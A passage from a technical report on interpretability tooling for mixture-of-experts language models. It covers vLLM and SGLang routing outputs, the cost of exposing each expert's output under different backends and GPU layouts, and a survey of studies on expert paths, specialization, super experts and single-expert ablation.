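Returning router decisions has little effect on speed or memory use. In vLLM's test, with 1,024 tokens in and 1,024 out, throughput fell by about 2%. The reserved block took about 14 megabytes per GPU, which matches the format (40 layers × 8,192 tokens × 22 experts × 2 bytes = 14.4 million bytes). Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, were identical with the feature on and off. Swift's figure for the slowdown is similar, at under 3%.

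Outside the fused kernels, the same line of vLLM's code produces both the gate weights and the expert choices, but vLLM copies only the choices. Adding the weights as 16-bit numbers would double the reserved block, but only to about 29 megabytes. Router logits would take more space. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 logits per token, compared with 384 expert choices.

### Missing and misleading entries

vLLM 0.21 leaves several gaps in the data. When a new prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one, vLLM reuses its stored results for that part instead of running the model on it again, and it marks those positions with −1 instead of an expert number. This happens often in interpretability experiments, which tend to compare many prompts that differ only near the end. In Python, −1 refers to the last item of a list, so code that uses the expert numbers to look up a counter can add all the missing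 entries to the last expert's total. A researcher can turn the reuse off, or copy the missing entries from the first request that contained the shared text.

Requests can also lose all their routing data. When memory runs short, vLLM may preempt a request, which means it pauses the request, frees its memory and processes the text again later. The routing recorded before the pause is lost, and the response contains `None` in place of the array, with no explanation. Long texts use more memory, so they are probably more likely to be affected, which could bias a study of routing in long documents.

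vLLM 0.21 can record routing for only some of the ways to divide a large model's work between GPUs. It stops with an error under sequence parallelism, which splits a text's tokens between GPUs, because each GPU would record only its own share. It also does not allow pipeline parallelism, in which different GPUs hold different layers, because the developers had not yet tested it. In every mode, vLLM returns the data only after the request has finished, so users cannot watch the routing while the model generates text.

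By July 2026 vLLM had rewritten the feature and closed some of these gaps. The new code matches routing data to locations in the KV cache, the memory where a serving program keeps attention results for tokens it has already processed. When vLLM reuses cached results for part of a prompt, it can also retrieve the routing for that part. It can do the same after a preemption if the cached results are still there. The new code also recombines routing data that sequence parallelism splits across devices.

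Storing the routing data takes extra ordinary memory, because vLLM reserves room for every position in the cache. It stores each expert number in one byte if the model has at most 256 experts and in two bytes otherwise. For Qwen3-30B-A3B this comes to 384 bytes per token, so a cache with room for 10 million tokens needs 3.8 gigabytes for the routing data.

The rewrite also changed the layer numbering. The version 0.21 array covers only MoE layers, while the July code includes every layer of the model. In a model like GLM-4.7-Flash, whose first layer is dense, the same position in the array can therefore refer to different layers in the two versions. In the July code, a dense layer's entries stay at zero, which is also the number of the first expert. A careful user can tell that these zeros aren't expert selections, because a layer can't select expert 0 eight times for one token.

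In the September 2026 code, vLLM stops with an error if a layer's number is too high for the array, whereas the July code silently left the layer out. vLLM still rejects fused kernels that cannot output their routing choices. The release notes for *v0.29.0* list support for routed-expert prompt offsets in the server's new Rust front end.

### SGLang's version

SGLang returns the same quantity as vLLM under almost the same name. The operator has to allow it when starting the server, and users then set `return_routed_experts` in each request. The array again has the shape tokens × layers × *k*, but SGLang uses 32-bit numbers and sends them as one encoded string that the user has to decode and reshape. The array's location in the response also depends on another setting when the user calls the OpenAI-compatible chat interface (SGLang). Code written for vLLM's output therefore needs changes to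 work with SGLang.

By default, SGLang returns the routing for the whole text, including the prompt. In a long conversation, this means returning the routing for early turns repeatedly, so callers can set a starting position to receive only the routing for the new part.

Researchers can easily misalign rows and tokens by one. If a prompt has 100 tokens and the model generates 50, the full array has 149 rows, because generation ends before the model processes the last token. SGLang also has a setting that skips the prompt and returns 50 rows, one for each generated token. Each of these rows holds the experts that ran in the pass that *produced* the token, when the model was processing the previous token. To find which experts processed the generated word "bank", a researcher has to look at the row after the one for "bank".

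SGLang can also lose data. If a user cancels a request while it holds no KV cache, SGLang returns an empty routing array. Separate commands record the server-wide distribution of tokens across experts, and these require an administrator's key.

The table compares the tools. "Layer output" means whatever the MoE module returns, which includes shared experts in some models.

| Tool | Routing data | Layer output | Read or change | Same across models |
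|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens 3 | Router scores, if the module returns them | Yes | Change the layer's input and output; scores come too late to change routing | Names yes, meaning of scores no |
| nnterp 1.3.0 | None | Yes | Both | Yes |
| NNsight | Whatever the model's code makes reachable | Yes | Both | No |
| Transformers (`output_router_logits`) | Router logits | No | Read only | Yes, where a model supports the option |
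| vLLM | Expert choices | No | Read only | Yes, but layer numbering varies by version |
| SGLang | Expert choices | No | Read only | Yes |

### What the expert choices leave out

Expert choices are enough to count how often each expert runs and to follow a token's path through the layers, but they are too coarse for many other questions. For example, two tokens can have the same eight experts in a layer, with one expert dominating the result for the first token and all eight contributing about equally for the second. Seeing this difference requires the gate weights.

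The choices also don't show how close the decision was. The eighth expert's score may have been far above the ninth's or almost equal to it. In a near-tie, a small change to the prompt can cause a switch between experts that means little, so a researcher comparing two prompts would want to know the margin, which requires the selection scores.

A user of vLLM's routing option also can't test whether an expert matters, because the option only reports which experts ran and a request has no field for choosing others. Reinforcement learning works without such a field in the serving program because it forces the expert choices in the training program.

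For an open model, a researcher can make up for much of this by combining tools. vLLM can generate thousands of answers quickly and record the expert choices for each. The researcher can use those choices to select interesting answers, then rerun only those in NNsight, with full access to the layer. Comparing the two runs also reveals any token whose experts differ. Outsiders can't do this with a model whose weights are private, even if its owner switches the routing option on.

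## What does it cost to expose each expert's output?

The serving programs return which experts ran, and the research libraries return the sum of those experts' outputs. No major tool returns each expert's output under a standard name. One reason is size, since in Qwen3-30B-A3B the selected experts' outputs take 2,048 times as much space as the expert choices. Another is that the fastest programs may never store the separate outputs where a hook could read them.

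### Why there may be no "expert 17" to hook

In the files of Qwen3-30B-A3B, each expert's three matrices have their own names, such as `model.layers.0.mlp.experts.17.gate_proj.weight` for expert 17. These names disappear when the model loads. VeOmni's *Transformers v5 MoE Weight Loading*, a page from the manual of a training framework, describes the new layout, in which each layer has two arrays that hold the weights of all 128 experts. The `gate_up_proj` array has size 128 × 1,536 × 2,048, and the `down_proj` array has size 128 × 2,048 × 768.

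Transformers packs the experts' weights together for speed. *Mixture of Experts (MoEs) in Transformers* (2026) explains that modern GPU programs process all the experts in one operation and need their weights in one continuous block of memory. Transformers therefore converts the files to this layout as it loads them.

PyTorch hooks attach to modules, but the packed layout puts all of a layer's experts in one module, where each expert is just a slice of two arrays. The notes for TransformerLens's Qwen3 adapter, in *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures.qwen3_moe module*, include this detail. It helps explain why the library's hooks stop at the edge of the MoE layer.

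Each expert's weights are still easy to reach, for example as `gate_up_proj[17]`. The downloaded files for some newer models, such as Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, also pack the experts' weights together. Qwen3-VL's files do too, but with two dimensions swapped, so a slice taken directly from them needs transposing (VeOmni).

### Which values exist in each backend

Transformers can run the packed experts in several ways, called backends. They compute the same formula but leave different intermediate values in memory. The table is based on Hugging Face's descriptions of the backends.

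| Backend | How it runs the experts | What exists between the layer's input and output |
|---|---|---|
| `eager` | A loop over the selected experts | Separate arrays for one expert at a time |
| `batched_mm` | Copies the selected experts' weights for every token, then multiplies everything in one batch | One row per token and selected expert |
| `grouped_mm` | Sorts the tokens by expert, then multiplies group by group in one operation | The same rows, sorted by expert |
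| `deepgemm` | The same, with a faster GPU program | The same rows, aligned to suit the hardware |
| `sonicmoe` | A few fused kernels | Some values, briefly, between kernels |
| `deepgemm_megamoe` | One fused kernel, including communication between GPUs | Nothing that Python code can read |

In the grouped backend, a researcher needs the list of offsets, which marks where each expert's group of rows ends, to find an expert's rows. If the router sends three tokens to expert 0 and five to expert 1, the offsets begin with 3 and 8. The multiplication function, described in PyTorch's *torch.nn.functional.grouped_mm*, takes the rows and offsets as plain arrays, so there is still no module for each expert.

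On a GPU, Transformers also switches a model set to `grouped_mm` to the `batched_mm` backend after processing the prompt, because copying weights is faster when generating a few tokens at a time. Code that finds expert 17 from the offsets would work on the prompt but fail on the first generated token.

Fused kernels differ in which intermediate results they keep. *SonicMoE* (Guo, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) describes three kernels for the forward pass. The first computes the activations inside the experts and writes them to GPU memory. The second reads those activations and writes the expert outputs. The third applies the gate weights to the outputs and sums them. The expert outputs are therefore in GPU memory briefly, but the next layer can reuse that space.

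Other designs combine the last two steps. The image and video model in *MoE-ViE* (2026) uses a kernel that multiplies by the down matrix, applies the gate weight and adds the result straight into the layer's output, so the activations reach memory but the expert outputs never do. *Fuse-All MoE Inference Kernel with Load Balancing on TPUs* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a kernel, built at Meta for Google's chips, that keeps the activations on the chip and writes out one row of expert output for each token and selected expert. An interface that guaranteed either quantity on every system would fail on one of these two kernels.

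Guo and colleagues give good reasons for storing the expert outputs, at least briefly. If the outputs aren't stored, many parts of the GPU have to add to the same memory location in whatever order they finish. The result can then vary between runs, and 16-bit sums lose accuracy. Adding outputs this way also doesn't fit the usual ways of exchanging data between GPUs. So a hook point for expert outputs may be more practical in fast software than it first appears.

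vLLM has kernels of both kinds. Some return the expert outputs separately and leave the weighting and adding to a later step, while others return the finished sum. When vLLM runs a model from its Transformers code, it replaces the experts with its own fused version (vLLM), so the eager loop isn't available there. Even a single class can behave in several ways: one of NVIDIA's expert layers uses different code for training, for fused inference and for ordinary inference.

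### What no interface can get around

The separate expert outputs can't be recovered from the combined output, even with the gate weights. In one layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the combined output gives 2,048 equations for 16,384 unknowns.

The layer runs only the selected experts, so getting an unselected expert's output takes extra computation. LLM Compressor, a tool for shrinking models, includes a version of the Qwen3 layer that sends every token to every expert (LLM Compressor's *llmcompressor.modeling.qwen3_moe*). For Qwen3-30B-A3B, this means running 128 experts per token instead of 8, or 16 times the expert computation. Training adjusts an expert mainly through the tokens routed to it, so its output for other tokens may mean little.

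Fast code can blur the difference between an expert's output and its contribution to the sum, which includes the gate weight. NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.components.moe.experts* documents a setting that applies the gate weight either after the down matrix or earlier, inside the activation step. Without a bias, both give the same contribution, because multiplying by a matrix is linear:

$$g\,(D a) = D\,(g a)$$

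Here *a* is the list of activations in the expert and *D* is its down matrix. If the code applies the weight before the down matrix, it never computes the unweighted output *Da*, and a hook after the down matrix reads the weighted contribution instead.

vLLM can also apply the weight to the expert's input. That is a different calculation, because an expert isn't linear: halving its input doesn't halve its output. And in one of vLLM's routines, the multiplication by the gate weights overwrites the array of expert outputs. A hook that keeps a reference to that array, and not a copy, will end up with the contributions without any warning.

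Liu and colleagues note that some models normalize each expert's output before adding the outputs together. For those models, an interface would have to specify whether "expert output" means the vector before or after normalization.

### How much space each option takes

The sizes follow from the model's dimensions, which a tool should read from the model itself. The default configuration in Hugging Face's *Qwen3MoE* has 24 layers, half as many as the 30B model, so using it would halve every figure.

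All sizes below cover the whole model, with two bytes per number except for the router logits, which have four.

| Quantity | Numbers per token | Size per token | Size for a million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert choices | 384 | 768 bytes | 0.8 GB |
| Gate weights | 384 | 768 bytes | 0.8 GB |
| Router logits | 6,144 | 25 kB | 25 GB |
| Combined outputs | 98,304 | 197 kB | 197 GB |
| Activations inside the selected experts | 294,912 | 590 kB | 590 GB |
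| Selected experts' outputs | 786,432 | 1.6 MB | 1.6 TB |
| All experts' outputs | 12,582,912 | 25 MB | 25 TB |

A single short prompt poses no problem, since the selected experts' outputs for 100 tokens take up only 157 MB. Size becomes a problem sooner with remote access. At 100 megabits per second, the outputs for a 1,000-token text would take about two minutes to download, while the expert choices would take well under a second.

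In this model, the activations take less space to store than the expert outputs because each expert is narrower than the hidden size. Multiplying the activations by the down matrix gives the outputs. In Mixtral, whose experts are 14,336 neurons wide, the outputs are smaller than the activations.

Guo and colleagues point out that developers are moving towards more and smaller experts, which increases the amount of expert output to expose. If a developer halves the width of each expert and selects twice as many, the computation and the number of activations stay the same, but the number of output vectors doubles.

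### Ways to avoid the cost

The simplest option is to switch to the eager backend, which *Mixture of Experts (MoEs) in Transformers* recommends for debugging and as a reference for correct results. Calling `set_experts_implementation("eager")` on a loaded model does this. Each expert then runs separately in a loop, but it still isn't a module, so the researcher has to access a variable inside the loop to get its output. nnterp uses the same fragile method for attention probabilities.

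The loop is also slow. *MoE Expert FFN Backend*, a blog post by nsd9696, reports that in tests on the 100-billion-parameter model Solar-Open, the grouped backend was about 4 times as fast as the loop on average, and up to 10 times as fast with compilation. The loop's speed is acceptable for a few hundred prompts but probably not for a server with many users.

Recomputing the outputs later is usually better for anyone who has the weights. The research libraries can all save the MoE layer's input. To get expert 17's output, the researcher multiplies that input by `gate_up_proj[17]` and splits the product into two lists. The researcher then applies SiLU to one list, multiplies the result by the other list, and multiplies that product by `down_proj[17]`. This takes about 4.7 million multiplications per token.

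Saving the inputs of all 48 layers takes 197 kB per token, an eighth of the space needed for the expert outputs. A study of one expert in one layer needs 4 kB per token and 9.4 MB of weights, so it could run on a laptop. Similarly, to save memory during training, NVIDIA's library can discard the values inside the experts and recompute them when needed.

Recomputation also makes it possible to change one expert's output without a hook inside the layer. If *y* is the combined output and *e* is the new vector for expert 17, the researcher replaces *y* with

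$$y' = y + g_{17}\,(e - E_{17}(h))$$

This works only if *y* is the sum before any normalization and *h* is the vector that the experts receive. In NVIDIA's Nemotron models, for example, a latent projection shrinks the vector before it reaches the experts. The recomputation must also include any steps specific to the model, such as DeepSeek-V4's limits on the activations.

Many studies don't need whole vectors. The length of each expert's output is one number, so the lengths for all 384 selected experts take 1.5 kB per token at four bytes each. Multiplying each length by its gate weight gives the size of that expert's contribution. These sizes don't show whether two large contributions point in opposite directions and cancel out. To detect that, a tool could also return the dot product of every pair of selected experts' outputs in each layer, including each output with itself. This adds 36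 numbers per layer, or 6.9 kB per token for the whole model.

Another useful summary is how far each output points in some direction *u*, such as the direction that makes the model favor one answer over another. This doesn't even require the expert output to exist, because

$$u \cdot (D a) = (D^{\top} u) \cdot a$$

For each expert, the researcher computes *D*ᵀ*u* once, which gives 768 numbers, and takes the dot product of those numbers with the expert's activations. Guo and colleagues use the same identity in training to compute the gradients of the gate weights without keeping the expert outputs, so this method could work with kernels that keep only the activations. But the researcher has to choose *u* in advance, and has to run the model again to try a new direction if nothing else was saved.

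A more flexible option is to run the researcher's own function on the server, as NDIF does. For example, to average every expert's output over a million tokens, the server can add up the outputs as they appear and return 50 MB of averages instead of 1.6 TB of vectors. But the function has to run before the memory is reused, and the server has to use a backend that writes the outputs to memory. On a shared server, switching to a slower backend for one experiment could slow everyone else's.

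### A callback before the sum

NVIDIA's training library NeMo AutoModel already gives researchers access to each expert's output. Its expert layers accept an optional function, `post_expert_output`, which runs after the down matrix and before the layer combines the outputs. The function receives an array with one row for each pair of token and selected expert and returns an array for the layer to use, so it can read the outputs and change them. It works with the grouped backend, so researchers don't have to fall back on a loop.

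The callback would need some additions to serve as a research interface. It receives only the array, without expert numbers or token positions, so a researcher looking for expert 17 has to get the routing separately. The documentation for one of the three expert classes specifies that the gate weights are applied after the callback runs, but for the other two it specifies only that the callback runs before the tokens are combined. Because the library can rerun a layer during training to save memory, a callback that counts tokens could count some of them twice.

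In AMD's training software, a fused kernel left some communication code with no hook point to attach to, so the developers added a module that computes nothing and only carries hooks (AMD's *mega moe*). Developers of a research library could do the same for the expert outputs by passing them through a module that returns them unchanged. Ordinary PyTorch hooks would work on that module.

### Do different backends give the same outputs?

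Their outputs are almost the same but rarely identical. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. Most models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the next number after 256 is 258. Adding 1 to 256 rounds back to 256, so doing it twice still gives 256, but adding the two ones first gives 258.

Backends sum values in different orders and at different precisions. NVIDIA's *core.inference.moe.vllm_fused_moe* documents a kernel that applies the gate weights and adds the experts' outputs in 32-bit precision. Liu and colleagues also use 32 bits for that step, but they keep running totals inside the experts in bfloat16 to save memory. They call accuracy checks on the whole model essential. Small numerical differences between backends can change which experts a later layer selects.

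A researcher should therefore record and intervene with the same backend wherever possible. Anyone who recomputes expert outputs can check them by taking their gate-weighted sum and comparing it with the model's combined output. Differences below 1% are normal, and somewhat larger ones can appear where contributions nearly cancel. A large difference everywhere suggests a mistake, such as applying the gate weights twice or forgetting a shared expert.

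Running both versions in 32-bit precision makes such mistakes easier to see. A change note for Transformers, reproduced by SemanticDiff, describes a test of this kind on OLMoE-1B-7B. It compared gradients computed with the experts spread over several GPUs against those from a single GPU. The gradients agreed for only 3 of 179 parameters, and many of the errors were as large as the gradients. After the developers added a missing sum, all 179 agreed to within 0.003%. Researchers who use gradients to estimate which components matter would have got badly wrong answers from the earlier version.

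### When the experts are on several GPUs

Large models usually spread their experts over several GPUs. Each GPU runs its own experts, and the system adds up the partial results. With 128 experts on eight GPUs, expert 17 would typically become number 1 on the second GPU, so an interface has to translate between the model's numbering and each GPU's numbering.

A hook on one GPU may also read a partial sum, which is easy to mistake for the full combined output because it has the same shape. In *INC-MoE* (2026), each GPU adds the weighted contributions of its own experts into a single buffer, so the GPUs combine partial sums, not separate expert outputs. NVIDIA's inference kernel keeps a row for every selected expert, but the rows for experts on other GPUs contain undefined values. Averaging over the whole array would mix real outputs with whatever was already in memory.

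Expert outputs are easier to read from the Meta design. Each output goes to the device responsible for its token, into a row determined only by the token and the expert's position in that token's list of selected experts. This holds even when the system moves an expert's work to another device to balance the load. The row doesn't identify the expert, so a tool still needs the list of selected experts to label the output. The tool must also account for any extra rows. For example, the kernel in *GC-MoE* (2026) puts the shared expert's output in the same buffer, right after the selected experts' outputs.

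Summaries help here too, but some help more than others. Each GPU can compute the lengths of its own experts' outputs and send back a few numbers. Dot products between experts on different GPUs require moving whole vectors, unless the system already collects a token's outputs in one place, as Meta's does.

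## What have studies of routing and experts needed to record?

Expert outputs can take up thousands of times as much space as expert choices, so it helps to know which questions need them. Some studies used little more than the IDs of the chosen experts. Others needed each expert's output, or had to switch off one expert at one token. Researchers disagree about whether a single expert is a meaningful unit, partly because they recorded different things.

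### Expert paths

Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, asked whether tokens that follow the same expert path have similar meanings. They ran about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish text through gpt-oss-20b and recorded each token's top-ranked expert in nine middle layers. Then they grouped the tokens whose experts matched in all nine layers. With 32 experts per layer there are about 35 trillion possible paths, so random routing would have produced only one or two matching pairs.

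Many of the groups made sense. One contained "overseas" and two Chinese words for it. Another had "cholesterol", "sugar", the Spanish word for fat and the Chinese term for blood lipids. The same token could also take different paths. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, colons went through visibly different sequences of experts depending on whether they appeared in a Python type annotation, introduced a list or were part of a clock time.

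This experiment needs only expert choices, so an outsider could in principle repeat it on a private model if the owner offered an option like vLLM's. The choices would have to be ranked, because the path uses only the top-ranked expert in each layer.

### Splitting the router input

To explain the paths, Ye and colleagues split the hidden state at each layer into a part that can affect the router's choice and a part that cannot. This requires the router's matrix *W*. The router only multiplies its input *h* by *W*, so it responds only to the part of *h* that lies in the directions spanned by *W*'s rows. A standard factorization, the singular value decomposition, gives a matrix *V* whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors covering exactly those directions. Then

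$$h_{\text{vis}} = V V^{\top} h, \qquad h_{\text{blind}} = h - h_{\text{vis}}, \qquad W h_{\text{blind}} = 0$$

Suppose a toy router has two experts, with rows (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0). For the input (3, 2, 5), the logits are 3 and 5. The visible part of the input is (3, 2, 0) and the blind part is (0, 0, 5). Changing the input's last number to 50 would leave both logits the same, although the experts would still receive the new number. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the visible part has at most 128 of the 2,048 dimensions.

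The split is exact for the vector that the router multiplies, but it needs a small correction for the residual stream before normalization. A larger blind part makes the normalization shrink the whole vector, including the visible part, so all the logits shrink by the same factor. In a router without biases, their ranking stays the same but the gate weights become more even.

Ye and colleagues then trained probes, simple classifiers that predict something from a model's internal values, on six models using about 2 million tokens. Probes trained on the visible part predicted the layer's top expert about 99% of the time, but the next layer's top expert only about 35% of the time. Probes trained on the blind part predicted the next layer's top expert about 65–75% of the time. The blind part also contained most of the information about a token's language, identity and position. Ye and colleagues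 conclude that the experts in one layer turn material that its router cannot use into a signal for the next router. Some of the blind part's advantage may come from its size, since it has 15 times as many dimensions as the visible part in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

Their numerical test of meaning used this split rather than the expert paths. At each of the nine layers, they clustered tokens by the visible part, the blind part or the whole hidden state, then grouped tokens whose clusters matched in every layer. Ten tokens sampled from a group included an average of 4.3 distinct tokens when clustered by the visible part, 1.1 by the blind part and 1.4 by the whole state. The visible part therefore brings different words together, while the blind part mostly collects repeats of one word. But an automated scorer found at least 95% of the groups interpretable in all three cases. The test also doesn't measure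 how often a real expert path has a single clear meaning, and the evidence on that question is a set of examples.

### Router logits and usage counts

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, recorded hidden states, router logits and how often each expert ran. They argue that expert usage simply reflects how similar the hidden states are. For two tokens *a* and *b*, the logits differ by

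$$W h_a - W h_b = W (h_a - h_b)$$

so similar inputs must have similar logits. Measurements in five models agreed. The reverse doesn't hold: the plots also include many pairs of tokens with different hidden states and similar logits.

Logits can show changes in a router's confidence that a list of chosen experts would not. Wang and colleagues shuffled or reversed the tokens in 16 texts and found that the router's highest softmax score tended to be lower than on the original texts.

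Their other experiments needed only usage counts, but over long texts. They ran solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems, written by 60 models, through three MoE models. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80% of the routing. Two models' solutions to the same problem shared about 60% of these experts, and one model's solutions to two different problems shared about as many.

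The routing of a prompt also poorly predicted the routing of the answer. In its later layers, gpt-oss-20b used nearly the same experts for a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon, but the patterns diverged once it began to answer the question. Keeping only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers raised the loss on prompts by less than 10%, but did much more damage on answers. Researchers therefore also need the routing for generated tokens, which vLLM and SGLang return.

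### Explaining routing with residual-stream features

Lasy and colleagues combined expert choices with the residual stream to describe in plain language when each expert runs. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from tens of thousands. Each direction, called a feature, ideally corresponds to one recognizable concept, such as text about anatomy.

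To find the features that matter for an expert, they calculated its routing margin,

$$m_i = r_i - \tau_i$$

where *r_i* is the expert's logit and *τ_i* is the *k*-th highest logit among the other experts. The expert runs if the margin is positive. In a layer that selects two experts, with logits of 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 and −1.0, the second expert has a margin of 0.9 and the third has −0.9. Lasy and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each active feature added to the margin. They kept 45 features per expert, favoring those that pushed the margin up mainly on tokens where the expert actually ran.

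Claude Sonnet 5 then described the expert from examples of each feature, some where the expert ran and some where it didn't. GPT-5.6 Luna used the description to predict whether the expert would run in new texts. The predictions were scored by F1, which combines the share of predicted runs that were right with the share of actual runs found, and has a maximum of 1. On gpt-oss-20b, the descriptions scored 0.49, about 65% higher than the 0.30 for a list of each expert's 100 most common tokens. The conference abstract by Lasy and colleagues gives an earlier figure of 57%. On the smaller OLMoE-1B-7B, the descriptions scored 0.60 and the token lists 0.34.

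The descriptions often joined unrelated topics. One expert ran on C and C++ preprocessor commands and on herbs and spices. Lasy and colleagues measured this by grouping features by meaning into about 50 clusters. In one layer of gpt-oss-20b, an expert's 20 most predictive features fell into 11.3 clusters on average. They would fall into 1 cluster if they shared a single topic and about 16.6 if they were assigned at random, so experts are more coherent than chance but still cover many topics. Lasy and colleagues call this superposed specialisation.

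Their method needs the residual stream, expert choices, router logits, gradients and a good autoencoder. In layer 16 of gpt-oss-20b, where the autoencoder was least accurate, a simpler probe that used the largest residual-stream values predicted routing better (0.56 against 0.44). Lasy and colleagues used 100 million tokens to train an autoencoder for OLMoE. The hidden states for that many tokens would be a download of about 410 GB per layer, so training for a private model would probably have to run on the owner's servers.

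### Neurons inside experts

*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) examines whether expert neurons are more often monosemantic than neurons in dense models. A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one concept and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones.

They used *k*-sparse probing, where *k* is the number of neurons, not experts. For each concept, they picked the *k* neurons whose average activation differed most between tokens with and without the concept, and trained a classifier on those neurons alone. The model represents the concept in one place if one neuron works nearly as well as 64, and spreads it out if the classifier needs many.

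Herbst and colleagues tested 58 concepts in 12 models, including parts of speech and elements of LaTeX and code. One neuron often did nearly as well as many in MoE models, but it usually did worse in dense models. OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses about 1 billion parameters per token, beat the dense OLMo-7B. Sparser routing also seemed to help. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs one in 16 of its experts, scored higher than Mixtral, which runs one in four.

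The comparison probably favors MoE models somewhat. Herbst and colleagues reported the best result from any layer or expert, so Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 6,144 experts, had far more chances at a good result than a dense model with a few dozen layers. They also tested each expert only on the tokens that the router had already selected for it, which would be about 310 of the 5,000 tokens for each concept if routing were even.

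This study needed the activations inside each expert, recorded after the expert's two lists were multiplied together. Expert choices and combined outputs would not have been enough.

### Labels from expert outputs

Herbst and colleagues then labeled whole experts. An expert can run on a token and contribute almost nothing, so they ranked texts by the expert's largest contribution in each one (its gate weight times the length of its output vector). For each expert, they gave Gemini 3 Flash Preview the top 20 texts and the words that the expert's output favored most where its contribution was largest. They found these words with the logit lens, which multiplies the expert's output by the matrix that the MoE model uses to score the next token. Gemini wrote a one-sentence label, and a second step tested it on ten texts where the expert was active and ten where other experts were. Most labels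 had an F1 above 0.8. For example, one OLMoE expert closes LaTeX brackets, and one Qwen3 expert responds to the names of Iranian provinces, counties and districts.

They checked some labels with direct logit attribution, which estimates how much a contribution raises the score of a particular word. If *u_t* is the direction for word *t*, adjusted for the model's final normalization, the estimate is

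$$A_{i,t} = g_i \; u_t \cdot E_i(h)$$

Researchers tested 30 labeled OLMoE experts on 20 sentences each. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, they measured how much the expert raised the score of "room" when the model processed the preceding "the". In most cases, the labeled expert ranked first or at least in the top eight in its layer.

The top-eight result is weaker than it seems because OLMoE runs exactly eight experts, so any expert that runs and raises the word's score is in the top eight. The stronger evidence is that in 80% of cases the same experts did not run on sentences written for other experts. Herbst and colleagues call this test causal, but they did not remove an expert, so the test doesn't show what the model would do without it.

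### Super experts and factual recall

A few experts matter far more than the rest. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025), Su, Li and colleagues found these experts while looking for the source of massive activations, a few values in the residual stream that can be up to 100,000 times larger than the others. They recorded the largest value that each expert's down-projection matrix produced. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, three experts reached 744, 540 and 430, while the next highest reached 63.5.

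Removing those three experts, out of 6,144, raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) from 8.70 to 59.86. Removing random experts left it at 8.71. In DeepSeek-R1, removing ten super experts cut the score on Math-500, a set of mathematics problems, from 97.6% to 4%. Su and colleagues trace the damage to attention sinks, tokens to which many later tokens give a large share of their attention. Super experts create the massive activations on these tokens, and the normal pattern of attention collapses when those experts are removed.

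The measurement required storing only one number per expert, but it needed each expert's output separately, because the combined output would not show which expert was responsible.

Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, where they looked for the experts that help a model recall a fact. They used prompts such as "Virginia State Route 33 is located in" and measured the difference between the logits of the right answer, "Virginia", and a wrong one, "Milan". They then added noise to the tokens that name the subject, which weakened the model's preference for the right answer. Finally, they restored part of the original computation to see how much of the preference returned.

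First they restored one layer's combined output at the last token. Then they restored only one expert's contribution, by subtracting its noised contribution from the layer's output and adding the clean one. They counted the contribution as zero in any run where the router did not select the expert.

In the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, restoring the combined output of layer 44 raised the logit difference by 0.90. Restoring only expert 69 raised it by 0.46, about half as much, but clearly more than the average for the layer's other selected experts. The effect was specific to the fact, since expert 69's contribution from a different prompt did not help. But restoring the right contribution never made the correct answer the model's top prediction.

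In Mixtral, by contrast, restoring layer 19 raised the logit difference by 0.46, but restoring the most promising single expert raised it by only 0.10. Restoring the two selected experts together worked better than restoring other pairs. Restoring the combined output worked in both models, so that test could not have revealed this difference between them. To find it, Lu and colleagues needed each expert's contribution in both runs and a way to change the layer's output.

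They did not reroute the token or rescale the remaining gate weights. Their figures therefore measure what an expert contributed under the routing that occurred, not what would happen if the router could no longer choose it.

### Removing one expert at one token

To shrink an MoE model, developers often remove experts that score low on routing statistics. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested whether such statistics predict which experts matter for an individual token. They used four statistics: how often an expert runs, its average gate weight when selected, the average size of its activations and how much they vary.

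They tested five layers in each of three models, OLMoE-1B-7B, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. At each of 200 token positions, they ranked the selected experts by one statistic, removed the highest-ranked expert and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. Then they repeated this with the lowest-ranked expert. If the statistic is useful, removing the highest-ranked expert should worsen the prediction more.

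None of the 60 combinations of statistic, layer and model passed the test. The effect size, which is the average difference divided by its standard deviation, was always below 0.23. A later ranking of experts by the gate weight at the token itself worked only in the last layer of OLMoE, where the effect size was 0.231.

The contrast between these results is weak. In the last layer of Qwen1.5-MoE, the variation in activations had nearly the same effect size, 0.222. Engmann and colleagues rejected that result because a second statistical test gave a weaker *p*-value of 0.036. For OLMoE's gate weights, the second test gave 0.019, which also misses their threshold of 0.01 for that group of tests. The study therefore gives good reason to distrust averages over many tokens, but only weak evidence that the gate weight at each token works better.

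Most of the selected experts in OLMoE's early layers made little difference to the loss. In layers 0 to 9, removing seven of the eight selected experts raised the average loss by at most 0.083. The same removal in the last layer raised it by 0.431, but the median change was below 0.02. Most of the increase therefore came from a minority of tokens, which a tool that returned only the average effect would not show.

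These results are compatible with the work on super experts. Su and colleagues removed experts for every token, including the attention sinks, whereas Engmann and colleagues removed one expert at a single position. Engmann and colleagues also tested only layers 1, 7, 13, 20 and 26, and the super experts of DeepSeek-V2-Lite are in layers 3 and 4.

The routing data from vLLM or SGLang would not be enough for an experiment like this, because the researcher has to remove one expert's contribution at one token and measure the model's next prediction.

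### Are experts meaningful units?

Four of these groups reached different conclusions about what an expert does:

| Study | What it recorded | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Herbst and colleagues | Expert choices, gate weights, activations inside experts, expert outputs | Most experts perform a narrow task |
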